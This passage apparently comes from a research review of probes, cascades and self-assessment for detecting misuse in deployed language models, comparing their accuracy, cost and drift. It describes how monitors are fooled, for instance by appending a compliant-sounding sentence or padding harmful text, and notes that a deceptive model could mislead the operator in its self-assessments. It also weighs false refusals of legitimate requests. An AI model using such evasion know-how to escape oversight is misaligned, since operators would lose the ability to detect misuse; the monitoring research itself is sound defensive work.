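| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 |

The textual cues that predict the label differ between benchmarks. *SafePyramid* (2026) pairs conversations with rules. Word counts from the rule alone predict the label well, while those from the conversation alone score exactly 0.500, so a classifier can guess the label from which rule the prompt contains. In AIReg-Bench, the style of the documents predicts the labels, even though human experts assigned them. DynaBench's 0.982 comes from training and testing within its test set. A lexical baseline trained on the official training set did little better than chance on that test set, so this shortcut would not help a probe trained elsewhere.

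OmniCompliance, the main dataset in the study, covers 20 areas, including privacy law, financial regulation and the rules of online platforms. Each case originally ended with its outcome, such as a fine. When Sadhu and colleagues removed the outcomes, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the text also contains clues to the label. Even a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews reached 0.914.

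Before the experiments, the researchers set a target that the probe should beat the best simple baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of the 20 areas. It did so in 11. They also found that a random direction scored 0.714 on average, not 0.5, when they chose its layer the same way as the probe's, so an AUROC of 0.952 is less impressive than it looks.

### Deleting and replacing the rule

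Sadhu and colleagues then changed the rule in each OmniCompliance prompt and refitted the probe.

| Text given to the model | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule shuffled in from the same area | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from a different area | 0.955 |
| Rule without a scenario | 0.563 |

Deleting, shuffling or replacing the rule did not significantly lower AUROC in any of the 20 areas. Deleting the rule also made almost no difference on four larger models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

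The researchers refitted the probe each time, so this experiment mainly shows that the scenarios predict the labels without the rules. Even a probe that could apply a rule would not be more accurate for doing so here. To show that a probe cannot apply the rule, researchers would need scenarios whose labels change when the rule changes.

The first test used 208 scenarios, each paired with one rule that allowed the conduct and one that forbade it. The existing probe scored 0.502, while a logistic regression trained on these pairs reached 0.874. But the scenario always violated the stricter rule, so the new probe could have recognised strict rules without considering the scenario.

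### A crossed case

To remove this shortcut, Sadhu and colleagues applied the crossed design to rules and scenarios. In the invented example below, which follows their method, each row is a rule and each column is a scenario.

| | A company has kept a customer's record for 60 days | A company has kept an employee's record for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete customer records within 30 days and employee records within 90 | violating | compliant |
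| Delete customer records within 90 days and employee records within 30 | compliant | violating |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so neither alone predicts the label. To get all four cells right, a detector has to identify whose record it is, find the limit for that kind of record and compare it with 60 days.

Adding up separate evidence from the rule and the scenario doesn't work either. Suppose a classifier gives the two rules scores of r₁ and r₂ and the two scenarios scores of s₁ and s₂, then adds the rule and scenario scores for each cell. The scores of the two violating cells sum to (r₁ + s₁) + (r₂ + s₂), and those of the two compliant cells sum to (r₁ + s₂) + (r₂ + s₁). These sums are equal, so the violating cells cannot both score higher than the compliant ones. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the language model has already combined the rule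 and the scenario in its hidden state.

The benchmark contains 200 groups of four prompts across eight areas of regulation. A numerical comparison determines every label, so no judge's errors can affect the results. Guessing would get all four prompts in a group right 6.25% of the time.

| Detector | AUROC | All four prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| Existing difference-of-means probes, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0.0–3.5% |
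| Best probe refitted on crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, one-token answer | 0.507 | 0.0% |
| Same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The best refitted probe was a small neural network on Qwen3-8B. Refitted probes scored at most 0.507 on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, while logistic regression reached 0.616 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger models may represent more of the answer, but no probes on models above 8 billion parameters were tested on this benchmark.

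The judge's improvement shows that the benchmark is solvable, but Sadhu and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that step-by-step reasoning is necessary or sufficient. They tested the reasoning judge on only 40 of the 200 groups, with one prompt and one random seed, and it used more computation than the one-token judge.

The one-token result suggests why the probes failed. If the model cannot give the answer immediately after reading the prompt, its hidden states may not yet contain it. A probe that reads the hidden states after the model has reasoned might do better. The benchmark is also demanding because every case requires the model to look up a number and compare it with another. A rule against misrepresenting the sender of an email may be easier for a model to apply in one pass.

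### Finding a rule without applying it

Latent Policy Guard's failure is more surprising, because it is designed to apply policies the user supplies. *LPG* (2026) reports that the model compresses its reasoning into a few internal vectors and runs about five times as fast as the strongest guard that reasons in text.

Sadhu and colleagues gave the guard 200 violating cases from the crossed benchmark, each with the violated rule and four irrelevant ones, and it flagged 182. When they replaced the violated rule with its counterpart, which allowed the same conduct, only 7.1% of those 182 verdicts changed to safe. Removing the violated rule changed 44.5%. The guard correctly gave the violated rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time, so it could find the relevant rule, but what the rule said had little effect on its verdict.

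### The signal that remains

If the probe isn't applying the rule, it must be using something that violations of different rules share. A single direction fitted on all 20 areas of OmniCompliance scored 0.953, about the same as separate directions for each area. The signal also depends on the tone of the last few words. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end made the probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught, while adding a misleading sentence to the beginning had almost no effect.

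To test how general the signal is, Sadhu and colleagues combined 11 datasets, four about compliance and seven about harmful content, and held out each in turn, much as Fomin did. The probe's average AUROC on the held-out datasets was 0.728, the same as that of the lexical baseline, which uses word counts. But the probe did much better than the baseline on OmniCompliance (0.783 compared with 0.523) and much worse on legal questions (0.549 compared with 0.865).

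When the researchers left a whole family of datasets out of training, performance on that family fell to about chance. Probes trained on compliance averaged 0.552 on harmful content, and those trained on harmful content averaged 0.476 on compliance. The second average includes 0.784 on OmniCompliance and 0.294 on financial questions, where the probe tended to rank compliant answers above violating ones. The probes therefore detect a sense of violation that is broader than any one rule but not universal.

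*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) found a similar problem with harmful requests. Schwarz trained difference-of-means probes on five models, using openly harmful requests and ordinary instructions, then tested them on 70 pairs, each matching a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. At the original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Schwarz concludes that such probes rank risk well but do not provide a usable boundary between harmful and legitimate work.

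### Training for one fixed policy

An operator with a single policy can argue that its probe doesn't need to read the rule, because the labels already apply it. If the limit is always 30 days for customer records and 90 days for employee records, the crossed example becomes easy. At 60 days, every customer record violates the policy and every employee record complies, whatever the prompt says about the rule. The Iris probe works this way, with Reflection AI's policy built into its labels.

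Schwarz's results support this reply. When he trained classifiers on the matched pairs themselves, AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 on the three models he tested. The trained classifiers also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The hidden states therefore contained the distinction, but classifiers trained on the broad data had not learned it. However, a lexical baseline trained on the matched pairs reached 0.955, and adding hidden states to text features gave no clear improvement. Part of the rise in AUROC may therefore come from wording that the pairs share.

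When a policy changes, the probe still needs retraining on new labels, and those labels have to cover the cases that the change affects. Cutting a retention limit from 90 to 30 days changes the label only for data kept between 31 and 90 days. If the training set contains few such cases, the retrained probe will hardly differ from the old one, and the problem will barely show in its average accuracy. The operator needs new training examples from this range, and separate test cases to check that verdicts change there and nowhere else.

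Sadhu and colleagues' probe learned the general signal of violation from only ten labelled pairs per area, reaching an AUROC of 0.939. Learning exactly where a new limit falls may take many more. An operator whose customers each set their own policy would also need separate labels for each policy.

### Training a classifier to read the rule

Another option is to train the language model along with the classifier, so that its hidden states combine the rule and the case. This gives up one advantage of a probe, which is that it can use a model the operator is already running.

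In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with two simple classifiers on its last hidden state. One chooses between "compliant" and "violation", and the other between "safe" and "unsafe". They then edited rules on matters such as publication, data storage and retention, without any retraining. They used 30 cases whose correct label changed with the edit and 30 whose label stayed the same.

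The compliance classifier was right both before and after the edit on 21 of the 30 changed cases and on all 30 unchanged ones. But when the retention limit fell from 90 to 30 days, its answer stayed the same on all six cases that should have changed. The safety classifier got all 30 changed cases right but labelled six legal 14-day retentions unsafe. Neither classifier reliably compared the number of days with the limit. Still, the compliance classifier's success on most of the other edits shows that a model can respond to some rule changes without writing out its reasoning.

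Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of situations in which one changed detail reverses the correct action, such as whether a request arrives before or after a deadline. The model got both situations right in 98.7% of new synthetic pairs, up from 30% before training. On 36 real questions about insurance, company policies and contracts, it scored 50% both before and after. The synthetic pairs change the situation but not the rule, so the model could have learned a fixed procedure. Rajput and colleagues had not yet run the test that changes only the rule.

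Changing the rule during training addresses that gap more directly. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained partly on edited rules, with exemptions added or limits moved and the labels recomputed to match. Its developers warn that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will adapt its judgement.

### Detecting small elements and combining them by logic

GAVEL detects small elements of activity and combines them using AND, OR and NOT, so a classifier doesn't need to interpret the rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues define 23 elements. A small recurrent network takes the output of the model's attention layers as input and estimates the probability that each element is present at each token.

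If an operator removes "click" from the phishing rule given earlier, a conversation that contains only content creation and an instruction to click will no longer trigger it. The new rule always takes effect without retraining, but mistakes in detecting the elements remain.

GAVEL can also produce a score for rules that require several elements together. For k elements with probabilities P₁ to P_k, the score is their geometric mean:

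S = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_k)^(1/k).

Two elements with probabilities of 0.9 give a score of 0.9. If one element is missing and its probability falls to 0.1, the score falls to 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would fall only to 0.5.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, election propaganda and tax scams. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 violating conversations and 500 compliant ones on closely related topics. The researchers set aside 50 of the violating conversations for choosing thresholds. Like GAVEL, the comparison classifier used Mistral-7B's activations, but it learned each kind of misuse as a whole. The table gives false-positive rates.

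| Compliant conversations | Classifier for whole categories | GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Related to phishing | 35% | 0% |
| Related to elections | 12% | 2% |
| Related to tax scams | 1% | 2% |
| Ordinary chats from UltraChat | 3% | 8.8% |
| Everyday dialogues from DialogSum | 0% | 0.8% |

GAVEL's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every kind of misuse and averaged 0.99, compared with 0.97 for the other classifier. GAVEL flagged far fewer conversations close to phishing than the other classifier did, but almost three times as many ordinary chats. An operator would notice the increase in flagged ordinary chats more, because they make up most of its traffic.

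The setup of the comparison also favours GAVEL. The researchers trained the other classifier only on violating conversations, with no hard negatives, so the result doesn't show that GAVEL would beat a phishing probe trained on good matched pairs. GPT-4.1 also wrote both the training texts for the elements and the test conversations, which may have made the elements easier to recognise.

On existing datasets, using elements and rules written by an automated tool, GAVEL caught 76% of phishing cases and 91% to 98% of cases in three other categories. Rozenfeld and colleagues report no false-positive rates for these tests. Although the training texts were in English, the elements worked well in other languages, with phishing recall of 95% in Spanish and 86% in Mandarin.

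The researchers also compared GAVEL with GPT-4 as a text monitor. The two did about equally well on plain conversations. When the attacker mixed the harmful text with unrelated material, GPT-4's recall on phishing fell to 55%, while GAVEL's was 97%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current text monitor might do better. GPT-4 already had higher recall than GAVEL (91% compared with 71%) on tax scams in which the model had instructions to avoid detection.

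GAVEL's logic can combine only what its elements detect, and in these tests an element counted as present if it appeared anywhere in the conversation. The rule therefore did not check whether the elements belonged together. If a model drafts a newsletter and later tells the user to click "Save", it has created content and given an instruction to click, which is enough to satisfy the phishing rule. Errors like this may explain some of the false alarms on ordinary chats. Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest that checking shorter stretches of the conversation could help.

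The 23 elements also leave out distinctions that a policy may need. For example, the phishing rule ignores whether the sender is genuine. A retention rule would be even harder to express. "Customer record" and "kept for a period" could both be elements, but AND, OR and NOT cannot compare 60 days with a limit of 30. The system would need an element for each range of days, or a separate program to extract the number and compare it.

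## Probes in deployed systems

Almost every prompt that reaches a deployed model complies with the usage policy, which limits what even an accurate probe can do alone. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 violate the policy, and its probe has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe flags 90 violating prompts and 9,999 compliant ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

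The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If π is the share of prompts that are violating, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

When violations are this rare, improving recall barely helps precision. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add ten correct flags, but the 9,999 false ones would remain. For half the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or nine false flags per 100,000 compliant prompts. Probe studies often report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is more than 100 times higher.

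An operator that blocked every flagged prompt would refuse about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 90 violations. Anthropic and Google have instead built systems that use a probe to select prompts for a check that requires more compute.

### Adding a second check

In a two-stage system, or cascade, the probe scores every prompt and a language model examines only those that score above a threshold. Suppose the language model also has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant prompts it receives. It would keep 81 of the probe's 90 correct flags and about 100 of its 9,999 false ones, raising precision from 0.9% to 45%.

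That calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the compliant prompts that a probe flags tend to be difficult to classify, such as a defender's question about malware. If the language model also wrongly flagged 10% of these prompts, about 1,000 false flags would remain and precision would be 7%.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the cost of such a system as

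C = c₁ + f·c₂.

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs per prompt of the first and second stages, and f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. The formula leaves out harmful prompts because they are a negligible share of real traffic. If the second stage costs as much as the model it protects and the probe costs 0.1% as much, checking every prompt with the second stage doubles the running cost. Checking every prompt with the probe and sending 1% to the second stage adds 1.1%.

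Experiments from 2025 used about 70,000 synthetic training prompts, half of them requests for information about building biological weapons. They compared probes on a large Claude 3 model with smaller Claude models fine-tuned on similar data. A probe that used a moving average performed between two of the smaller models, which cost about 2% and 9% as much to run as the large one. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest model, which cost 0.6% as much.

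The moving-average probe was more useful as a first stage before a classifier based on the largest model, where it cut computing costs more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. Some of these two-stage systems did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the probe screened out harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged.

The second stage checks only the prompts that the probe flags, so the recall of the whole system cannot exceed the probe's. The operator therefore has to set the probe's threshold low and accept many false flags. This is acceptable because a false flag at this stage uses some computation but does not interrupt the user.

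### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic used this approach to protect Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its previous system checked prompts and responses with separate language models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

The initial design was a cascade of two language models. The first model cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second model on all traffic (1/3 + 0.1). The first model accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost, even though it was meant to save money.

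The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe. The second stage combines a probe's score with that of a separate language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system uses an eighth as much compute as the cascade without probes, and less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier they started with. If the first stage used no compute but still passed on 10% of traffic, the system would use only 4.3 times less compute than the earlier cascade. The rest of the reduction must come from other changes, perhaps including passing less traffic to the second stage.

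The second stage includes the probe because the probe and the language model make different mistakes, so their combined score can be more accurate than either score alone. A classifier that uses little compute can therefore still be useful after one that uses much more has examined the same conversation.

In a shadow deployment, where the classifiers ran on production traffic without affecting conversations, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 per million. If only 100 exchanges per million were violations, at least 400 of those flags would be false. The flag rate limits how many users the system would interrupt, but it does not show how many violations the system missed.

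### Gemini's probes and long inputs

Google's cascade has two thresholds. For a prompt with probe score s, Kramár and colleagues use the rule

- compliant if s ≤ τ₁
- ask a language model if τ₁ < s < τ₂
- violating if s ≥ τ₂.

With τ₁ = 0.1 and τ₂ = 0.95, for instance, a score of 0.03 would let a prompt through, a score of 0.6 would send it to the language model, and a score of 0.98 would flag it immediately. Anthropic's design always runs a second check before acting. Google's design saves computation by skipping that check in the clearest cases, but its false-positive rate at τ₂ must be very low, because no later step corrects a prompt flagged by mistake.

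Kramár and colleagues tested the rule on requests for help with cyberattacks, using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes were about as accurate as Flash or the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted to classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe for most prompts and sending 8% to Flash gave a lower error than any probe or language model alone, though the error bars were wide. A cheaper cascade still beat Flash alone at about 1/50 of Flash's cost.

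These comparisons use the weighted error described earlier, which counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily. The researchers could adjust the probes' thresholds to suit those weights, but they could not do this for the language models, which gave only a single verdict. They also tried eight other prompts for the language models, but none improved the results significantly.

The main obstacle to deployment was long inputs, on which mean pooling and attention probes missed most attacks. Training on long prompts is slow because the probe needs a hidden state for every token. At one layer with 4,096 numbers per state and two bytes per number, the states take up 0.8 megabytes for a 100-token prompt and 8 gigabytes for a million-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues attribute the slowdown to moving this data through memory.

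They therefore excluded long inputs from training and validation and looked for designs that would still work on them, such as the maximum and short-window rules described earlier. An automated search started from an attention probe and found a design that beat the existing ones with a bootstrap probability above 95%. The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs.

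Good performance required both a better design and varied training data. The published error rates come from the experiments, not from Gemini's live traffic. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then deployed systems that use a probe as the first stage.

### The Iris probe compared with text monitors

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe has to find the harmful parts of long conversations in which the company's model, Beam, uses tools. Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with three language models, each given the cyber policy, that rated every chunk from 0 to 100 in a single call. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The table gives the percentages flagged in 6,282 test conversations.

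| Monitor | Harmful chunks | Harmless chunks | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris probe | 93.1 | 10.8 | 94.1 | 5.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7 | 7.2 | 92.6 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6 | 5.1 | 90.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0 | 3.5 | 85.8 | 4.8 |

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, but they caught nearly the same share of harmful conversations. Flagging one chunk is enough to catch a conversation, so Kimi K3 could miss many chunks and still catch the conversation. At this threshold, the probe's lead on chunks matters little to an operator who reviews whole conversations afterwards.

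The probe also flagged more harmless chunks. Most of the difference comes from harmful conversations, where it flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.8% in wholly harmless conversations. Many of the flagged chunks that Alfano and colleagues examined appeared to be mislabelled, but the 20-point gap in recall still partly reflects a looser threshold for chunks. A fairer measure is the AUROC restricted to false-positive rates of up to 10%, on which the probe scored 0.884 and Kimi K3 0.781.

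The probe's lead grew with a stricter threshold, set to flag at most 1% of harmless validation conversations. At that threshold, the probe caught 80% of harmful conversations, compared with 73% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 65% for Kimi K3. Measured by chunk, recall fell to 65% for the probe and 28% for Kimi K3.

Two further tests used data from other sources. The first contained 3,217 harmless coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, some with more than a million tokens. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 18 sessions (0.56%), while the text monitors flagged at most 0.09%. The text monitors had fewer chances to raise a false alarm, because they scored each session as a whole while the probe scored every token.

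The second test used isolated requests from CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta. It had 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. The thresholds stayed the same.

| Monitor | Recall, 1% setting | False positives, 1% setting | Recall, 5% setting | False positives, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris probe | 67.6% | 2.00% | 78.7% | 5.73% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6% | 0.13% | 75.5% | 2.93% |
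| GLM-5.3 Flash | 62.2% | 0.27% | 76.7% | 3.33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.7% | 0.13% | 74.8% | 2.27% |

The probe caught more harmful requests than the other three monitors at both settings, but it also raised more false alarms. It had the highest AUROC of the four, at 0.962. When AUROC was restricted to low false-positive rates, the probe scored 0.867, below the text monitors' 0.877 to 0.893.

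If real traffic contained 100 violating prompts in a million, the probe at the stricter setting would flag 68 of them, along with about 20,000 prompts that weren't violating. Kimi K3 would flag 58 violating prompts and about 1,300 others. These figures are rough because Kimi K3's false-positive rate of 0.13% is based on one wrongly flagged prompt out of 750.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attack attempts succeeded; with it, 0.56% both succeeded and escaped detection. Results on ordinary traffic and recorded attacks do not show that a monitor will withstand people who try to evade it.

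### The cost of running a probe

A probe needs little arithmetic, but it can still slow a service down. The server has to pass hidden states to the probe. If the probe is meant to stop harmful responses, the server also has to hold back each token until the probe has scored it. Alfano and colleagues measured this delay with Beam running on four graphics processors (GPUs) for up to 64 simultaneous users.

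When the probe shared a GPU with the language model, total output fell by 4.8% at 64 users, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%.

The second arrangement reduces total output by only 0.6%, but it uses five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU falls by about 20% unless the extra GPU can also serve other copies of the model. An operator short of hardware would do better to share a GPU, while one that cares most about speed might pay for the fifth.

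Servers also avoid repeating computation by storing results for text they have already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. These results usually include what the attention heads need but not the hidden states that a probe uses. If a probe has a memory, as Iris does, the server must therefore save that memory too, or the probe will lose its information about the earlier turns. Iris's memory is only 128 numbers, so it takes little space.

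### What hidden states add to the text

The judge that labelled the Iris test data also labelled more than a million training chunks for the probe, while the text monitors had only the written policy. The Iris results therefore cannot show that hidden states contain evidence of misuse that is missing from the text.

There is also a reason to doubt it in principle. A model computes its hidden states from the tokens, so another copy of the model given exactly the same tokens can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. Alfano and colleagues obtained hidden states for past conversations this way. A second copy that is given the system prompt, the reasoning and the tool results therefore has access to everything a probe could use.

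A probe has an advantage over a smaller, less capable text monitor because it uses the interpretation a capable model has already made, while the monitor has to interpret the text again. For instance, He and colleagues' probe worked on encoded prompts once the model could decode the cipher, but a text monitor that could not decode it would have only meaningless symbols to work with.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations, since their classifiers all learned from the same kind of data. Besides fitting probes, they retrained only the last layer of the largest model as a classifier. This added just one layer of computation, yet performed about as well as a separate model that needs roughly 25% as much computation as the largest one. Retraining the whole of the largest model gave slightly better results.

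The classifiers that reused most of the large model's computation did better on unfamiliar prompts than their loss on validation data would predict. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because these classifiers start from a larger model, which generalises better. On this evidence, reusing the original computation gives the benefit of a large model with little extra computation, but it does not appear to provide information that an equally large text monitor would lack.

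This comparison applies to a monitor that sees the whole conversation. If the monitor sees only the final response, for example because the operator does not store the model's reasoning, a probe can use information the monitor lacks.

### Asking the model to assess the conversation

A system can also reuse the computation by prompting the model to assess the conversation. In Anthropic's self-assessment, the system adds a short hidden instruction after each response. Claude then generates an assessment of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason. The server has already stored Claude's computation for the conversation, so Claude needs to process only the instruction and a few output tokens.

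Zhang and colleagues report that recall for Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, rises from the 78% mentioned earlier to 94% for high-priority conversations. Both figures are calculated by taking a stronger classifier's labels as correct, so a violation that this classifier also missed would not lower them.

*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the method adds less than 2% extra computation. It also describes a comparison of four model sizes, in which recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. Self-assessment therefore depends heavily on the model's ability, and an operator with a small model could not expect similar results.

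Anthropic trained Claude in two steps. First, Claude learned to imitate assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The loss covered only the assessment, so this training did not teach Claude to reproduce the harmful conversations. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for matching the expected format, harm category, refusal label and priority.

The researchers also removed all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, much like the category tests described earlier. Recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it remained at 80% or more. Fomin's probe caught less than half of the harmful requests when their whole category was missing from training. The two studies differ in their data, models and thresholds, but the contrast fits how the methods work. Claude can use information about fraud from the rest of its training,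 whereas a probe has to detect fraud using a direction learned from other violations.

A practical disadvantage of self-assessment is that it comes after the response, while a probe can stop a response as the model writes it. When Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block attacks immediately, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic uses it for later review instead. According to the same article, Claude also inherits the blind spots of the model that taught it, and a model willing to deceive users in its answers could deceive the operator in its assessments.

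The methods can work together, with a probe monitoring the response as the model generates it and self-assessment giving reviewers a reason and a priority afterwards. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers.

### When the model changes

A probe is trained on the hidden states of one model. If the developer updates that model, the same prompt produces different hidden states and may receive a different score, even though the policy has not changed.

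Suppose the hidden states of violating prompts lie at (3, 0) and those of compliant prompts at (1, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) gives them scores of 3 and 1, and a threshold of 2 separates them. If a model update then rotates all the hidden states by 60°, the scores become 3·cos 60° = 1.5 and cos 60° = 0.5. The violating prompts still score higher, so AUROC is still 1, but the old threshold misses all of them. If the rotation were 90°, both scores would be 0 and no threshold could separate them.

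The operator can tell these cases apart by running labelled prompts through the new model. If the probe still ranks them well, it only needs a new threshold. Otherwise it needs new weights. Some updates have milder effects. Tsatsos's study found that linear probes transfer from base to distilled models despite rotation, and Zhao and colleagues found that a harmfulness signal largely survived fine-tuning.

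Refitting a probe for a new model takes much less work than building one, because the labels describe the text and can be reused. The operator only has to replay the old conversations through the new model and collect the new hidden states. But the old responses will gradually become less typical of what newer models write, so the set also needs some fresh conversations. A text monitor does not need refitting when the model it protects changes, though a replacement monitor needs its own checks.

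### Thresholds that stop fitting

A change in traffic can also make a threshold unsuitable. Alfano and colleagues broke down the Iris results by conversation source, using the thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations overall.

| Source of conversations | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automated red teaming | 97.8% | 2.5% |
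| Deployment | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Handshake | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% |

The false-positive rate was almost eight times higher on Gray Swan's conversations than on red-teaming conversations. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 points, but the difference between deployment and red teaming is clearer. On SWE-chat's coding sessions, the rate was 0.56%. An operator whose customers moved from general programming to security work could see many more false alarms even if the model and probe stayed the same.

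A rise in false alarms is easy to notice when violations are rare. In the example of a million prompts, the probe flags 10,089 of them, or 1.009%, which is almost exactly its false-positive rate. If that share rises to 2%, either the false-positive rate has roughly doubled or the number of violations has increased about a hundredfold. Checking a sample of the flagged prompts will show which of these happened.

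A fall in recall is much harder to notice. If recall dropped from 90% to 45%, the number of flags would fall from 10,089 to 10,044, a change far smaller than ordinary daily variation. The operator therefore cannot tell from flag rates alone whether the probe still works. The operator needs to run a set of known violating prompts through the system regularly and add new kinds of violation as they appear.

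### Numerical differences between servers

The same model can give slightly different hidden states on different servers, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. In bfloat16, a common number format, 257 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 gives 258. Servers usually add numbers in a more precise format, so the real differences are smaller, but they can grow as a prompt passes through many layers.

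Changes in hardware, software or the number of prompts that a server processes together can change the order of calculation, which can slightly change the results. Storing the model's weights in fewer bits, as operators often do to save memory, can cause larger differences.

Rounding can change the verdict only for prompts that score close to the threshold. If two servers never differ by more than 0.02 in the score before the sigmoid, every prompt further than that from the threshold gets the same verdict on both. The operator can send the same prompts to each type of server and count how many verdicts change. Alfano and colleagues provide their probe for two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, so an operator that switches between them has reason to run this check.

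A fixed set of test prompts also catches simpler faults, such as a server that supplies activations from the wrong layer or a new chat template that shifts the last token. These faults can change every probe score while the language model still answers normally.

### Turning scores into alarms

A probe's score looks like a probability, but it reflects the mixture of prompts in the training data. To correct it, the operator can convert the score to odds and multiply by the ratio between the odds of a violation in use and those in training:

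odds in use = p/(1 − p) × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

Here π is the share of violating prompts in use and π₀ the share in training. Suppose half the training prompts were violating and the probe gives a prompt a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If one prompt in 10,000 is violating in use, the corrected odds are 9/9,999, or about 1 to 1,100. The score would have to reach 0.9999 for a violation to be as likely as not. The correction assumes that compliant and violating prompts each look as they did in training, so it is only a first estimate.

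The right response to a flag also depends on what each mistake costs. If q is the probability that a flag is correct, H the harm that blocking a real violation prevents and C the harm of blocking a legitimate request, then blocking is worthwhile when

qH > (1 − q)C.

For the flags in the opening example, q is 90/10,089. Blocking all of them makes sense only if stopping a violation does more than 111 times as much good as refusing a legitimate user does harm. That may be true for help with a biological weapon, but it is unlikely for help with a phishing email. A second check raises q, and milder responses, such as saving the conversation for review, lower C.

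Operators can also choose to accept more false alarms as models become more capable. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the requests it wants to stop, and it blocks everything inside that margin. The margin includes some harmless requests and some low-risk ones with both offensive and defensive uses. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, knowing that this would block more legitimate requests.

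Alfano and colleagues compared the timing of the first Iris alert with that of the first chunk labelled harmful across the 2,828 harmful test conversations. The alert came before that chunk in 10% of conversations, during it in 56% and later in 28%, and the remaining 6% had no alert. So even if the system stopped every conversation at the first alert, the first harmful chunk would get through in about a third of them.

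For slower decisions, such as suspending a customer, an operator can combine flags from many conversations. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups its self-assessment flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to its safety team. This once exposed more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

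Grouping flags by account works because false alarms rarely accumulate on one account. Suppose an ordinary customer has 100 conversations a day and each has a 1% chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more flags in a day is about one in 300. A customer with 20 violating conversations would receive about 16 flags at a recall of 78%.

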